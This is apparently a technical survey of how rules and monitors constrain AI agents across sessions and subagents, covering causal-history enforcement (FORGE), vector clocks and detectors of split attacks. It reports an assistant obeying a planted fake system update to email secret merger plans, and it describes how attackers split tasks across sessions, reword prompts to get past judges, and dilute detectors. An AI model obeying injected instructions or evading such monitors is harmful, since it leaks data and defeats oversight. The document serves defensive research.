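The result also applies less to some rules than to others, because it concerns answers that anyone can combine outside the service. A payment leaves a particular bank account no matter who requested it, so a company can count payments under R2 by bank account. Employees also can't easily obtain new identities, because their employer issues them. A public service that lets anyone open an account has neither advantage.

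### Verifying identities and comparing accounts

Sun and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs further evidence of who is behind a request, or that new identities must cost something. Identity checks can supply both. OpenAI already reviews applicants for its most capable cybersecurity models, and *Cybersecurity checks* explains that an approval covers only a particular person or service in a particular organization and project. Checks of this kind make a second identity harder to obtain, but they exclude people who can't prove who they are or don't want to. They also tie a long record of someone's work to a real name. Hashing an email address hides the name from the model provider, which can still connect everything that the person does under the hash. (A later section considers whether data protection law permits such long histories.)

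The alternative is to look for accounts that seem to be working together. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines the related conversations together. The monitor caught divided attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard monitor did, though its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. It caused negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

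Sun and colleagues adapted this design, and their version stopped no attacks within their limits on wrongful refusals. It used a small language model and saw only the requests, so it did not test the original design. Sun and colleagues also included thousands of harmless requests for exactly what the attacker wanted, whereas Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. Comparing accounts may therefore work well only when few honest users want the same things as an attacker.

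It also requires the service to examine one user's conversations alongside other people's. Security researchers, or students on the same course, may send similar requests without knowing each other, and one of them could lose access because of what the others asked. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate work, and lets users appeal. But according to *Safety checks*, OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier that its general safety checks have blocked.

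## The case for counting only what led to the action

R1 is meant to stop text on a web page from persuading the agent to email salaries to an outsider. That can happen only if both the text and the salaries reach the session that sends the email. The causal window counts events from any session, but only those that could have influenced the action. It therefore blocks Ana's email in session 2 but lets her email a receipt from session 3, which the user window would block.

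An agent can't get around a rule with this window by opening a new session, because the events behind any notes it carries over still count. The history is empty only if the agent carries nothing over.

The causal window also suits rules that require an earlier check. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that lets a coding agent publish code only after security scans have passed. A scan covers an edit only if the edit is in the scan's causal past, so the agent can't scan the code, change it and then publish it without a new scan. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a search feature that was open to attack and tried to publish it. The rule blocked the attempt. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and fixed it before publishing.

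### The happens-before relation

The causal past rests on a relation called happens-before, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978 for computers that communicate by messages. For agents, the entities are people, agents and tools. An event *e* happens before an event *f*, written *e* → *f*, in three basic cases:

- The same entity produced both, and *e* came first.
- *e* is the sending of a message and *f* is its receipt.
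- *e* is a tool call and *f* is its result.

The relation also holds across chains of events, so if *e* → *f* and *f* → *g*, then *e* → *g*. The causal past of an action *a* is the set of all events *e* with *e* → *a*. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. Ana's two transfers are concurrent in this sense, although they were 19 hours apart.

A log has to list concurrent events in some order, and that order can be arbitrary. Suppose one agent reads payroll data while another, which has no contact with it, emails a supplier. Either event could appear first in the log, depending on network delays. A rule that forbids email after any payroll read in the log would block the email if the read appeared first and allow it otherwise, even though the email and everything that led to it are the same in both cases.

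The result also depends on what counts as one entity. If all of Ana's sessions were a single entity, the order of events within it would link them all, and the causal window would become the user window. The example treats each session as a separate entity because each starts with an empty context, and Monday's note is the only thing that passes between them. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security in long-running agents, finds links of this kind by joining each write to a storage location with later reads of the same location. (A later section covers stored notes.)

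### How FORGE applies the rules

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which they called PCAS in the first version of their paper in February 2026. FORGE wraps the functions through which agents call tools and make web requests. It adds each message, tool call and result to an event graph, with an edge wherever one event depends on another. A model's output depends on every message in its history at that point. FORGE can't record actions that bypass the wrapped functions, such as those of a program that opens its own network connection.

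When an agent proposes an action, the enforcement point examines the action's backward slice (*W*(*a*) in the first section), which contains every event with a path to the action. The enforcement point waits until its copy of the graph includes the whole slice, so it can't allow an email merely because the record of a payroll read hasn't arrived yet.

Policy authors write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. The part before the symbol `:-` is true if everything after it is true, and `DependsOn(e, d)` means that event *e* depends on event *d*. Adapted to R1, with invented tool names, the rules would look like this:

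```
Tainted(e)   :- ToolResult(e, "web_fetch", _).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

HasSecret(e) :- ToolResult(e, "payroll_read", _).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_external_email"),
           Current(m), Tainted(m), HasSecret(m).
```

The first rule taints every web page the agent fetches. The second is recursive, so it taints anything that depends on a tainted event, directly or through any number of steps. The next two rules do the same for secrecy. Under the last rule, FORGE denies the email if *m*, the message from which the agent proposes it, is both tainted and secret. A deny rule overrides any rule that would allow the action.

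For Ana's email on Tuesday, FORGE would derive the following:

1. The web page in session 1 is tainted.
2. The agent had read the page when it wrote the note, so the note is tainted.
3. Session 2 reads the note, so the model's later output in session 2 is tainted.
4. The subagent's payroll data is secret, and so is the summary that the subagent returns.
5. The message proposing the email depends on both the note and the summary, so FORGE denies the email.

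Step 3 works only if the graph links reading the note to writing it. Palumbo and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose conversations normally share one memory. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and checked the messages between them.

### What the tests found

One of their tests of FORGE used a rule very close to R1. An assistant could read files and send email, and one file contained a fake system update with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". Without FORGE, the assistant complied in all five trials, although its written instructions forbade it. When FORGE enforced the rule, it blocked all six attempts to send the plans, and the assistant still completed a legitimate internal email in every trial. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

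A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while tool results contain hidden instructions meant to redirect it. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies in FORGE. One, from the FIDES system (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025), blocks any consequential tool call once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The other checks the sources of individual arguments, for instance whether an email address came from the user or from a trusted record. A third defense, a tool filter, had a model choose which tools to permit based on the user's request. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

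| Added defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, whole context | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, individual arguments | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

These figures count an attack as failed if FORGE blocked every tool call it needed. AgentDojo's own scoring counts some blocked attempts as successes, which gives attack success rates of 0.6 and 0.9 percent for the two FORGE policies. The few attacks that still worked only asked the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer, which requires no tool call that FORGE could block. The agent was the 2024 model GPT-4o, and newer models might resist more attacks unaided.

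τ²-Bench is a customer-service benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. The February version of the paper reported that compliance rose from 48 to 93 percent. The current version covers all 164 tasks and reports task success, which rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose from 38.6 to 69.7 percent, while on the other airline tasks it stayed at 84.8 percent. With 32 agents running at once, the typical decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side, and average task time changed by less than 7 percent.

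The multi-agent test used MALADE, a system of five agents that study whether drugs cause particular health outcomes. The rule required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They answered every question correctly in both conditions. With FORGE, the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

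All this is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but weak evidence for choosing the causal window over the session window. The AgentDojo and customer-service tests had one agent in one conversation, where everything the agent has read is in its causal past, so the two windows largely coincide. In MALADE, the approval rule narrowed the causal past to one agent's session so that an approval from an earlier session wouldn't carry over. None of these benchmarks compared the two windows on an action like Ana's email, where they give different verdicts.

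### Vector clocks and Causal Past Logic

FORGE gathers all events in one graph. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), each agent's software instead evaluates rules from the information that has reached that agent. Causal Past Logic is a language for guards, which are conditions at the branches of a workflow. Each branch belongs to one agent, which evaluates the guard locally.

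Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one number for every agent in the workflow. The entry for agent B is the number of B's events in the causal past of the agent keeping the clock. Each agent also keeps a view, which holds the latest values it has learned from the others, limited to what the guards need. Every message carries a copy of the sender's clock and view. The recipient compares the two clocks entry by entry and copies any higher number from the message, along with its associated values. At each event, including receiving a message, an agent adds one to its own entry.

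Suppose a TestRunner agent tests a code change, and a Committer agent may merge it into the main program if the tests have passed and haven't failed since. Both agents' clocks start at (0, 0), where the first entry is the TestRunner's.

| Event | Clock of the acting agent | Test status in the Committer's view |
|---|---|---|
| TestRunner: the tests pass | (1, 0) | None |
| TestRunner sends report 1 | (2, 0) | None |
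| Committer receives report 1 | (2, 1) | Passed |
| TestRunner: a further test fails | (3, 0) | Passed |
| TestRunner sends report 2 | (4, 0) | Passed |
| Committer evaluates the guard | (2, 2) | Passed, so it merges |
| Committer receives report 2 | (4, 3) | Failed |

When the Committer receives report 1, it takes the larger of each pair of entries in (0, 0) and (2, 0), then adds one to its own entry, which gives (2, 1). Its clock is (2, 2) when it decides, so its causal past includes the TestRunner's first two events but not the third, which was the failure. If the reports had arrived in the opposite order, the Committer's entry for the TestRunner would already have been 4 when report 1 arrived with a 2, and the old "passed" could not have replaced the newer "failed". Bollig's full example also requires a clean security scan and checks that both results concern the version about to be merged.

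As Bollig points out, a monitor with a log ordered by sending time would have detected the failure and blocked the merge. The Committer could not have known about the failure, so its decision was correct given what it had received. But the company still merged faulty code. That is a good reason to consult a central log if one is available in time, even though the failure is outside the decision's causal past.

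Bollig proves that the value an agent computes for a guard always matches the guard's formal definition at that event, and has checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The proof assumes that messages arrive with the clock and values their senders attached, so it doesn't cover tampering. When measured, the code-review guard took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate series of measurements, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. The timings don't include sending messages or running the models.

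Bollig also had a coding agent write guards for two small workflows, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results. One draft applied a condition to the history of the agent making the decision instead of the history of the agent that recorded the status. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake.

### Influence is hard to measure

Happens-before shows which events could have influenced an action, but not which ones did. Once a model has read a web page, any of its later output might reflect that page, so FORGE links all later output to the page. FIDES similarly gives each model response the labels of everything in the model's input. This approach is "sound but may be overly conservative", according to the FIDES paper. It is sound because it misses no influence that came through the input.

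The drawback is that a harmless page about the weather taints the rest of the conversation. The causal window still prevents the nurse who opens one patient chart from sending outside messages for the rest of her session. If every new session begins by reading the same memory file, one tainted note in that file can restrict them all, and the causal window becomes almost as broad as the user window. In AgentDojo, the agent could complete only a third of its ordinary tasks under the whole-context policy.

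Counting too much can instead make a rule like R3 laxer, as it did under the user window. FORGE's airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the causal history and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's "yes" to one change may satisfy the confirmation requirement for another. The retail policy accepts an old confirmation only if it matches the specific order.

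The alternative is to count only influences that someone can trace. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records where each argument of a tool call came from, and treats an argument with an unidentified source as if an attacker had supplied it. But an attacker can influence a decision without supplying any argument. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to send the payroll summary to Ana's usual supplier, whose address her agent then finds in the company's own records. The address is trustworthy even though the agent is sending the email because of the page.

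FORGE's argument policy deals with this by also checking that the user asked for that kind of action. It needs further rules for requests such as "delete the largest file", where the user never names the file and the policy has to work out which one is largest. In one case Palumbo and colleagues found, a user wanted a hotel in Paris within a price limit, and an attack made the agent book the most expensive one for the same dates. Their policy allowed the booking because it had no rule for the price limit. This happened three times in 4,745 attacked runs, all without the reminder of the user's request.

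Tracing can also rest on weak evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording how agents reach their results, distinguishes between links that a judge infers and links that the agent declares. It ranks declared links as the weakest, since an agent may cite a source that doesn't support its claim. Even an accurate log shows only that a subagent sent a message, not that the outcome would have been different without it.

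*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method that relies less on trust. The system estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in its context. The new response can't copy from the excluded messages, so a narrower label is easier to justify. Each rewritten response requires extra computation.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to the facts a policy starts from and calculates the probability of a violation. A company could use this to block Ana's email only when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the web page was to have influenced the note, and an estimate based on ordinary pages would be unreliable for a page written by an attacker.

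### Concurrent actions can break a limit

Spending limits are a more basic problem for the causal window, because better tracing can't solve it. Ana's $7,000 transfer has no causal link to the $4,000 one, yet together they exceed R2's limit. If her agent ran ten unconnected sessions, each could transfer $10,000 without breaking R2 under the causal window.

FORGE can add up amounts in an action's backward slice. One of its rules for the coding agent blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes are waiting for a security scan. This rule works because the edits are in the agent's own past. The same sum for Ana's transfer in session 3 would be $7,000 and would leave out Monday's payment.

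A defender of the causal window can reply that R1 should follow influence, but that totals, as in R2, need a separate mechanism: the enforcement point should keep a running total for the account or user. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's rate limits currently require policy authors to handle timestamps by hand, and suggest adding operators for time. These operators would make R2 easier to write, but they would still miss Monday's transfer if they examined only the backward slice.

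Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that one window suits every rule. Treating the running total as part of the causal history would not rescue the claim. If each transfer has to read and update the total, Monday's update happens before Tuesday's reading, and the $4,000 transfer enters the causal past of the $7,000 one. But if R1 followed the same link, every session that made a transfer would inherit the web pages and payroll data behind all earlier transfers. R1 would have to ignore the links through the total that R2 depends on.

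Approvals that allow only one action have the same difficulty. Suppose Ana approves a single email and her agent then starts two subagents. The approval is in the causal past of both, so each could send an email, and neither email would be in the other's causal past to show that the approval had been used. To stop the second email, the subagents' enforcement points would need a shared record of used approvals, just as R2 needs a shared total. (A later section covers how to keep such records and what they cost.)

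## How new sessions and split tasks weaken a rule

Under the session window, opening a new session loosens R1 and R2 but tightens R3, because the new session contains no approval. A short proof shows that these effects follow from the form of each rule.

### What lost events do to a rule

Let *H* be a history and *H*′ what remains after some events go missing, so that every event in *H*′ is also in *H*. A condition on a history is monotone if extra events can never make it false. "The history contains *a*" is monotone, because if *a* is in *H*′, it is also in *H*. Now take a rule of each form, with a monotone condition *C*:

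- "Forbid *b* after *a*" blocks *b* when *C* is true. If the rule blocks *b* under *H*′, then *C* is true of *H*′ and therefore of *H*, so the rule also blocks *b* under *H*. Losing events can turn "blocked" into "allowed" but never the reverse.
- "Allow *b* only after *a*" allows *b* when *C* is true. If the rule allows *b* under *H*′, then *C* is true of *H*′ and therefore of *H*, so the rule also allows *b* under *H*. Losing events can turn "allowed" into "blocked" but never the reverse.

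For R1, *C* is that the history contains both untrusted content and payroll data. For R2, *C* is that the transfers add up to more than $10,000, which is monotone unless the company subtracts refunds. Both rules block an action when *C* is true, so lost events can only loosen them. R3 allows an email when the history contains an approval, so lost events can only tighten it. It doesn't matter why the events are missing. (A later section covers events that expire.)

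This explains the table of Ana's three sessions. For the email in session 2 and the transfer in session 3, the causal window contains everything in the session window, and the user window contains everything in the causal window. From the narrowest window to the widest, the verdicts are:

- R1: allowed, blocked, blocked
- R2: allowed, allowed, blocked
- R3: blocked, blocked, allowed

Each verdict changes once, in the direction the proof requires. The windows don't always nest this way. If a colleague's agent had written the note, the causal window would include events outside Ana's user window, and we couldn't use the proof to tell which window is stricter.

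Some rules combine both forms, such as the AgentCore rule that each approval covers one transfer. This rule blocks the transfer if the whole history is lost, but one approval can cover two transfers if only the record of the earlier transfer is lost.

A company could use the second form to protect R1 against resets. Suppose the enforcement point records a "clean start" whenever it has checked that an agent begins with an empty context and no stored notes. A stricter R1 would allow external email only if the history contains a clean start and the agent hasn't since read both untrusted content and payroll data. If an application continued an old conversation under a new session ID, the new history would have no clean start, so the enforcement point would block its external emails. The drawback is that an agent with persistent memory would rarely qualify. (A later section covers what stored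 memory carries between sessions.)

The proof compares two verdicts on the same action after the same events. It doesn't compare whole runs, because an agent blocked under one window may then do something different.

### Limits per session multiply

If a rule allows at most *N* actions per session, someone can take up to *kN* actions over *k* sessions without breaking it. If R2 counts per session, five sessions are enough to transfer $50,000 in a day.

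Thresholds for human review multiply too when each session has its own count. If a person must review the third transfer in any session, an agent can make 40 transfers without review by making two in each of 20 sessions. Fernandez's five agents also multiplied the threshold, because each had its own count.

Lowering the limit would obstruct ordinary users without capping the total. To hold the total to $10,000 over ten sessions, the company would have to set the limit at $1,000 per session. Ana then couldn't make her $4,000 transfer in one session, while someone who opened 20 sessions could still send $20,000. The company could instead limit how many sessions each user may open, but that would require a record for each user, which it could just as well use to track the money sent.

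### Exact rules and statistical detectors

Splitting one course of action over several sessions, called fragmentation, has the same effect as losing events, because each session's history lacks what happened in the others. For an exact rule such as R2, a wider window restores the missing events. The rule then always returns the same verdict for the same record, and anyone can check that verdict by adding up the transfers. An exact rule can still block harmless work, as R1 blocks Ana's receipt under the user window, but its author can work out in advance what it will block.

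Many divided tasks break no exact rule in any window, because nobody listed the harmful combination of steps beforehand. In these cases, a company can use a statistical detector, which estimates the probability that a series of events belongs to an attack and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest people.

The proof doesn't cover detectors, because their estimates aren't monotone. A hundred ordinary messages can make a history look less suspicious, so a detector given a longer history can miss an attack it would have caught from one session.

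### Reading one session, the whole log or selected fragments

This happened in CSTM-Bench, the benchmark that *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* introduced. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains one attack of each of 26 types, 14 scenarios of ordinary work, and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. In every scenario, the agent has a written policy that determines what counts as a violation. For example, a customer-support agent must never share credentials.

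The two sets have the same harmless scenarios and differ only in the wording of some attack sessions. For the second set, a stronger model reworded sessions after a judge that reviews one session at a time had flagged them. The rewording was meant to get as many of them as possible past that judge.

Three detectors, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the scenarios. The first judges each session alone and flags the scenario if it flags any session. The second reads the full log of user messages in a single call. The third reads at most 50 messages, which its software selects because they differ most from examples of permitted requests.

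| What the detector reads | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Selected fragments | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

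With the original wording, the judge that read single sessions caught every attack, so reading more than one session only reduced false alarms. The reworded set is the better test of reading across sessions, because 12 of its attacks contain no session that the single-session judge would flag. The full-log reader caught only 5 of those 12.

The full-log reader lost nearly half its recall (the share of attacks it caught), even though the rewording was aimed at a different detector. The longest log filled less than 15 percent of the model's context window, so lack of space wasn't the reason. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* offers two explanations. First, both detectors are the same model reading the same kind of text, so wording that got past one tended to get past the other, even though file paths and web addresses that could have connected the sessions were still there. The second is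 dilution: in six reworded scenarios, the judge still flagged at least one session, but the full-log reader saw that session among many ordinary-looking ones and raised no alarm. An exact "forbid" rule could never lose an alarm this way.

Selecting fragments reduces dilution, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the selection. The attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so the detector, with its 50 places, never had to discard a suspicious message to make room. It also had its own prompt, which may explain part of its advantage, according to the paper. It missed one attack that the full-log reader caught. Together, the three detectors caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks, but a company that acted whenever any of them raised an alarm would also act on all their false alarms.

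The sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from 32 to 68 percent for 13 of 26 and from 54 to 86 percent for 19 of 26. The paper calls its results directional. All the scenarios are synthetic, one family of models did both the judging and the rewording, and nobody optimized the prompts. The text puts the number of attacks that the rewording hid completely from the judge at 14, but the results imply 12. The author, Ari Azarafrooz, works at Intrinsec AI, a security company that publishes a plug-in using a similar selection method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

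A detector also counts as catching an attack in time if it flags the scenario at all, even though the full-log reader produces its result only after the last session. The results therefore show how well the detectors recognize attacks afterwards, but not how many they could have stopped.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

An earlier experiment also found that selection matters. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and divided them into parts. A detector had to distinguish these parts from parts of similar questions that the models do answer.

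Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored an AUC of 0.60 when it judged one request at a time. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Training on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, which means the classifier still ranked single requests in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

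Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual requests. One defense read each user's most recent requests, fewer than 100, and failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of that window. Another scored every request and kept the 30 most suspicious, however old, in a buffer for a model to read together. With this buffer, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model apparently made better use of the extra history. The comparison slightly favors the buffer, since a user with several harmful requests gives a detector more evidence than one request does.

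The buffer reduced dilution but did not eliminate it. As harmful requests became a smaller share of a user's history, the false alarm rate still rose considerably for every classifier tested. The defense also assumes that the provider can connect all of a user's requests, which it can't do when the user has unlinkable identities.

### Detectors that link events

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on the connections between tool calls instead of asking a model to read text. It reconstructed 24 cyberattack campaigns from reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. In 13 of the campaigns, investigators had directly observed attackers using a language model. In another 6, nobody has confirmed that a model was involved. Agents carried out the divided tasks against mock targets in an isolated test environment, and their recorded tool calls became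 the attack data.

Each detector received a graph of tool calls and their results. Links connected a call to its result, neighboring events in a session, events that mentioned the same file, web address or machine, and calls with nearly identical arguments. Seven classifiers labeled each event as part of an attack or harmless. Four were graph neural networks, which pass information along the links, and three were conventional classifiers that received a summary of each event and its neighbors.

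The classifiers achieved F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged events that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack events that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. A judge that read single prompts performed near chance on the same data, because Mehta and colleagues had reworked the attack prompts until such a judge accepted them. The gap between the classifiers and the judge therefore doesn't measure how much a longer history helps.

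The comparison among the seven classifiers also does not isolate the value of looking across sessions, because all seven received links both within and between sessions, plus details of each event such as the tool used and the amount of data returned. A classifier could have found many attack events from these details alone.

### Are synthetic harmless sessions too easy to recognize?

The attack data in *FragBench* came from agents that really ran tools. For the harmless data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote complete session logs, including invented tool results, because running harmless tasks in the same environment would have cost too much. A classifier might therefore score well by learning to tell invented logs from real ones.

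The first version of the harmless data had this problem. It consisted of unrelated single sessions, which Mehta and colleagues found "almost trivially separable" from the attacks. They then matched the two sets in task length, writing style and the amount of text that tools return. They also had the model add realistic errors, such as missing files, to about 30 percent of the task fragments. These changes make the test harder, and the graph networks' lead of 3 to 5 points over the best conventional classifier suggests that the links carry some useful information.

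But other differences may remain. A software bug made tasks of eight sessions too common in the harmless data, and Mehta and colleagues left a full check for such differences to future work. The classifiers could see the size of each request and response, whether a call succeeded, and its position in the session, and these details may be slightly unrealistic in invented logs. Running even a few hundred harmless tasks in the same environment would show whether the scores hold up.

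For one attack campaign with very few events in the test data, the best detector classified 94.7 percent of events correctly but had an F1 of only 0.063. Since nearly all the test events were harmless, it must have flagged about 5 percent of the harmless ones. The low F1 means only about 3 in 100 flagged events belonged to the attack, unless the detector missed almost all of it. Attacks are likely to be rare in a real service too, so this result may be a better guide to everyday use than the overall score.

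### One message or the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares short and long histories more cleanly, although every history in it is a single conversation. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user divides a harmful task into steps, and in others, the agent follows an instruction planted in a tool result (a prompt injection). Harmless conversations and conversations in which the agent refuses serve as controls.

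They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. They also checked whether the first alarm came in time, which they defined as between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal. These are the results for monitors based on Google's Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Of all split tasks, first alarm in time | Injections caught | Of all injections, first alarm in time |
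|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation so far; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Whole conversation so far; the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Quotations that another model call selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The first two monitors both judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they read. Reading the whole conversation raised the share of split tasks caught from 78 to 94 percent, and of injections caught from 82 to almost 100 percent. This is good evidence that seeing earlier events helps a monitor, at least within one session.

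Reading more history wasn't enough if the monitor looked for the wrong thing. The third monitor also read the whole conversation, but it looked for a harmful intent behind the requested tasks. It did little better than chance on injections, and even its strictest threshold flagged 63 percent of harmless conversations. Selecting quotations worked about as well as reading everything and produced the most timely alarms on split tasks.

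Most alarms outside the time limits came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent before it has done anything harmful, often during preparatory steps. A company that cares only about preventing harm might accept them if honest users don't trigger them too often. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same conversations used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of timely alarms on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

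Refusals caused more false alarms. When the agent refused at the first harmful moment, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most models. If a company added such alarms to a user's history, the user could lose access over requests that the agent had refused.

This benchmark is also synthetic. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools for the new parts of the transcripts. Language models marked where harm began in the split tasks. In a check of 40 transcripts, two of them chose exactly the same message only 67.5 percent of the time.

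### A test on real traffic

The results of these four benchmarks are not enough to judge whether a wider window would do more good than harm in a working service, because that depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 10 are attackers. A detector with a session window catches 5 attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other users. With a user window, it catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent. The wider window stops 5 more attackers but also flags about 1,000 more honest users. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each attacker could do and on whether a flag leads to a quick human check or a blocked account.

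To settle the question, a service would need several months of real traffic in which investigators had established which users were attackers. It could run the same detector, with the same model and prompt, on events grouped first by session and then by user. Comparing the results at equal false-alarm rates would show how many more attacks grouping by user catches before harm occurs. The service should also report how many honest people each version flags and how long it takes to clear them.

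Known outcomes are hard to get, because a service mostly investigates the people its existing detectors have flagged. An attack those detectors missed would count as harmless traffic, so a wider window that caught it would appear to have raised a false alarm. Investigators would therefore also have to examine a random sample of unflagged users. If attackers are as rare as in the example above, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, so it would have to be much larger or concentrate on accounts where the two windows disagree.

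An exact rule is easier to test. A company can replay its log under both windows, list the actions on which R1 gives different verdicts, and have someone check whether each action did harm. Only the first difference in each history is fully reliable, because the agent might have acted differently afterwards if R1 had blocked it there.

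## What a subagent inherits from its parent, and what it returns

When an agent starts a subagent, it splits one task across two histories, much as a user does by opening a second session. This can happen without either agent trying to evade a rule, as when Ana's agent handed over the payroll summary because it was a separate job. But if the subagent starts with an empty history, it can read the salaries and email them to an outsider without breaking R1, even though its instructions came from an agent that had read a note influenced by an untrusted web page.

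Session IDs deal with this crudely. If the parent passes its own ID to its subagents, for instance inside a signed token, they all share one history. When one subagent reads payroll data, its siblings are then restricted too, even those that receive nothing from it. If a subagent gets a new ID instead, neither its history nor its parent's counts for the other. A more exact rule has to specify what the subagent takes on when it starts, what passes between the two agents while both are working, and what the parent takes on with the result. Operating-system researchers worked out such rules in the 2000s, because programs also start other programs and read their results.

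### Labels, messages and the right to remove a label

Asbestos, an experimental operating system from 2005, tracks which secrets each process (a running program with its own memory) may have seen. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe it in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. Every process has two labels, each with a level for every category of secret. The send label records how contaminated the process already is, and the receive label sets the most contamination it can accept. Process P may send a message to process Q only if, in every category, P's send level is no higher than Q's receive level. When the message is delivered, Q's send level rises to match P's in each category where P's is higher.

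In one example, two users work on the same machine. Each user's command shell has level 3, the highest, in that user's category. The first user's terminal accepts level 3 in the first user's category but only level 2, the default, in the second's. The first user's shell can therefore write to the terminal, but the second user's shell and any process that has received data from that shell can't.

Earlier systems of this kind usually let only a security administrator create categories or remove labels. In Asbestos, any process can create a category, which gives it the right to remove that category's label from data. The process can keep this right or share it. Messages from other processes don't contaminate a process in that category if it holds the right.

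Flume, a system that runs on top of Linux, has simpler rules, which are easier to apply to agents. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, gave each process *p* two sets of tags. *S*(*p*) lists the kinds of secret that *p* may have seen. *I*(*p*) lists the guarantees that hold for everything *p* has read, such as "a vendor has certified this." Without special rights, *p* may send a message to *q* only if

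*S*(*p*) ⊆ *S*(*q*) and *I*(*q*) ⊆ *I*(*p*).

In Flume, the receiver of a message must already have all the sender's secrecy tags, and the sender must have all the receiver's integrity tags. Flume has separate rights for adding and removing each tag from a process's own labels. A process with both rights for a tag can communicate as though it had added or removed that tag for the length of the message. Flume treats the network as a process with no secrecy or integrity tags, so a process can send data out only if it has the right to remove every secrecy tag it has.

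### What a new process starts with

HiStar (2006) came between Asbestos and Flume and borrowed its labels from Asbestos. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, also gave each thread a clearance, which is the highest label it may take on. When a thread starts another, the labels must satisfy

parent's label ⊑ child's label ⊑ child's clearance ⊑ parent's clearance,

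where ⊑ means "no higher in any category". The right to remove a category's label counts as the lowest level of all. A parent without that right therefore can't start a child that is cleaner than itself, and can't give the child a right that it lacks.

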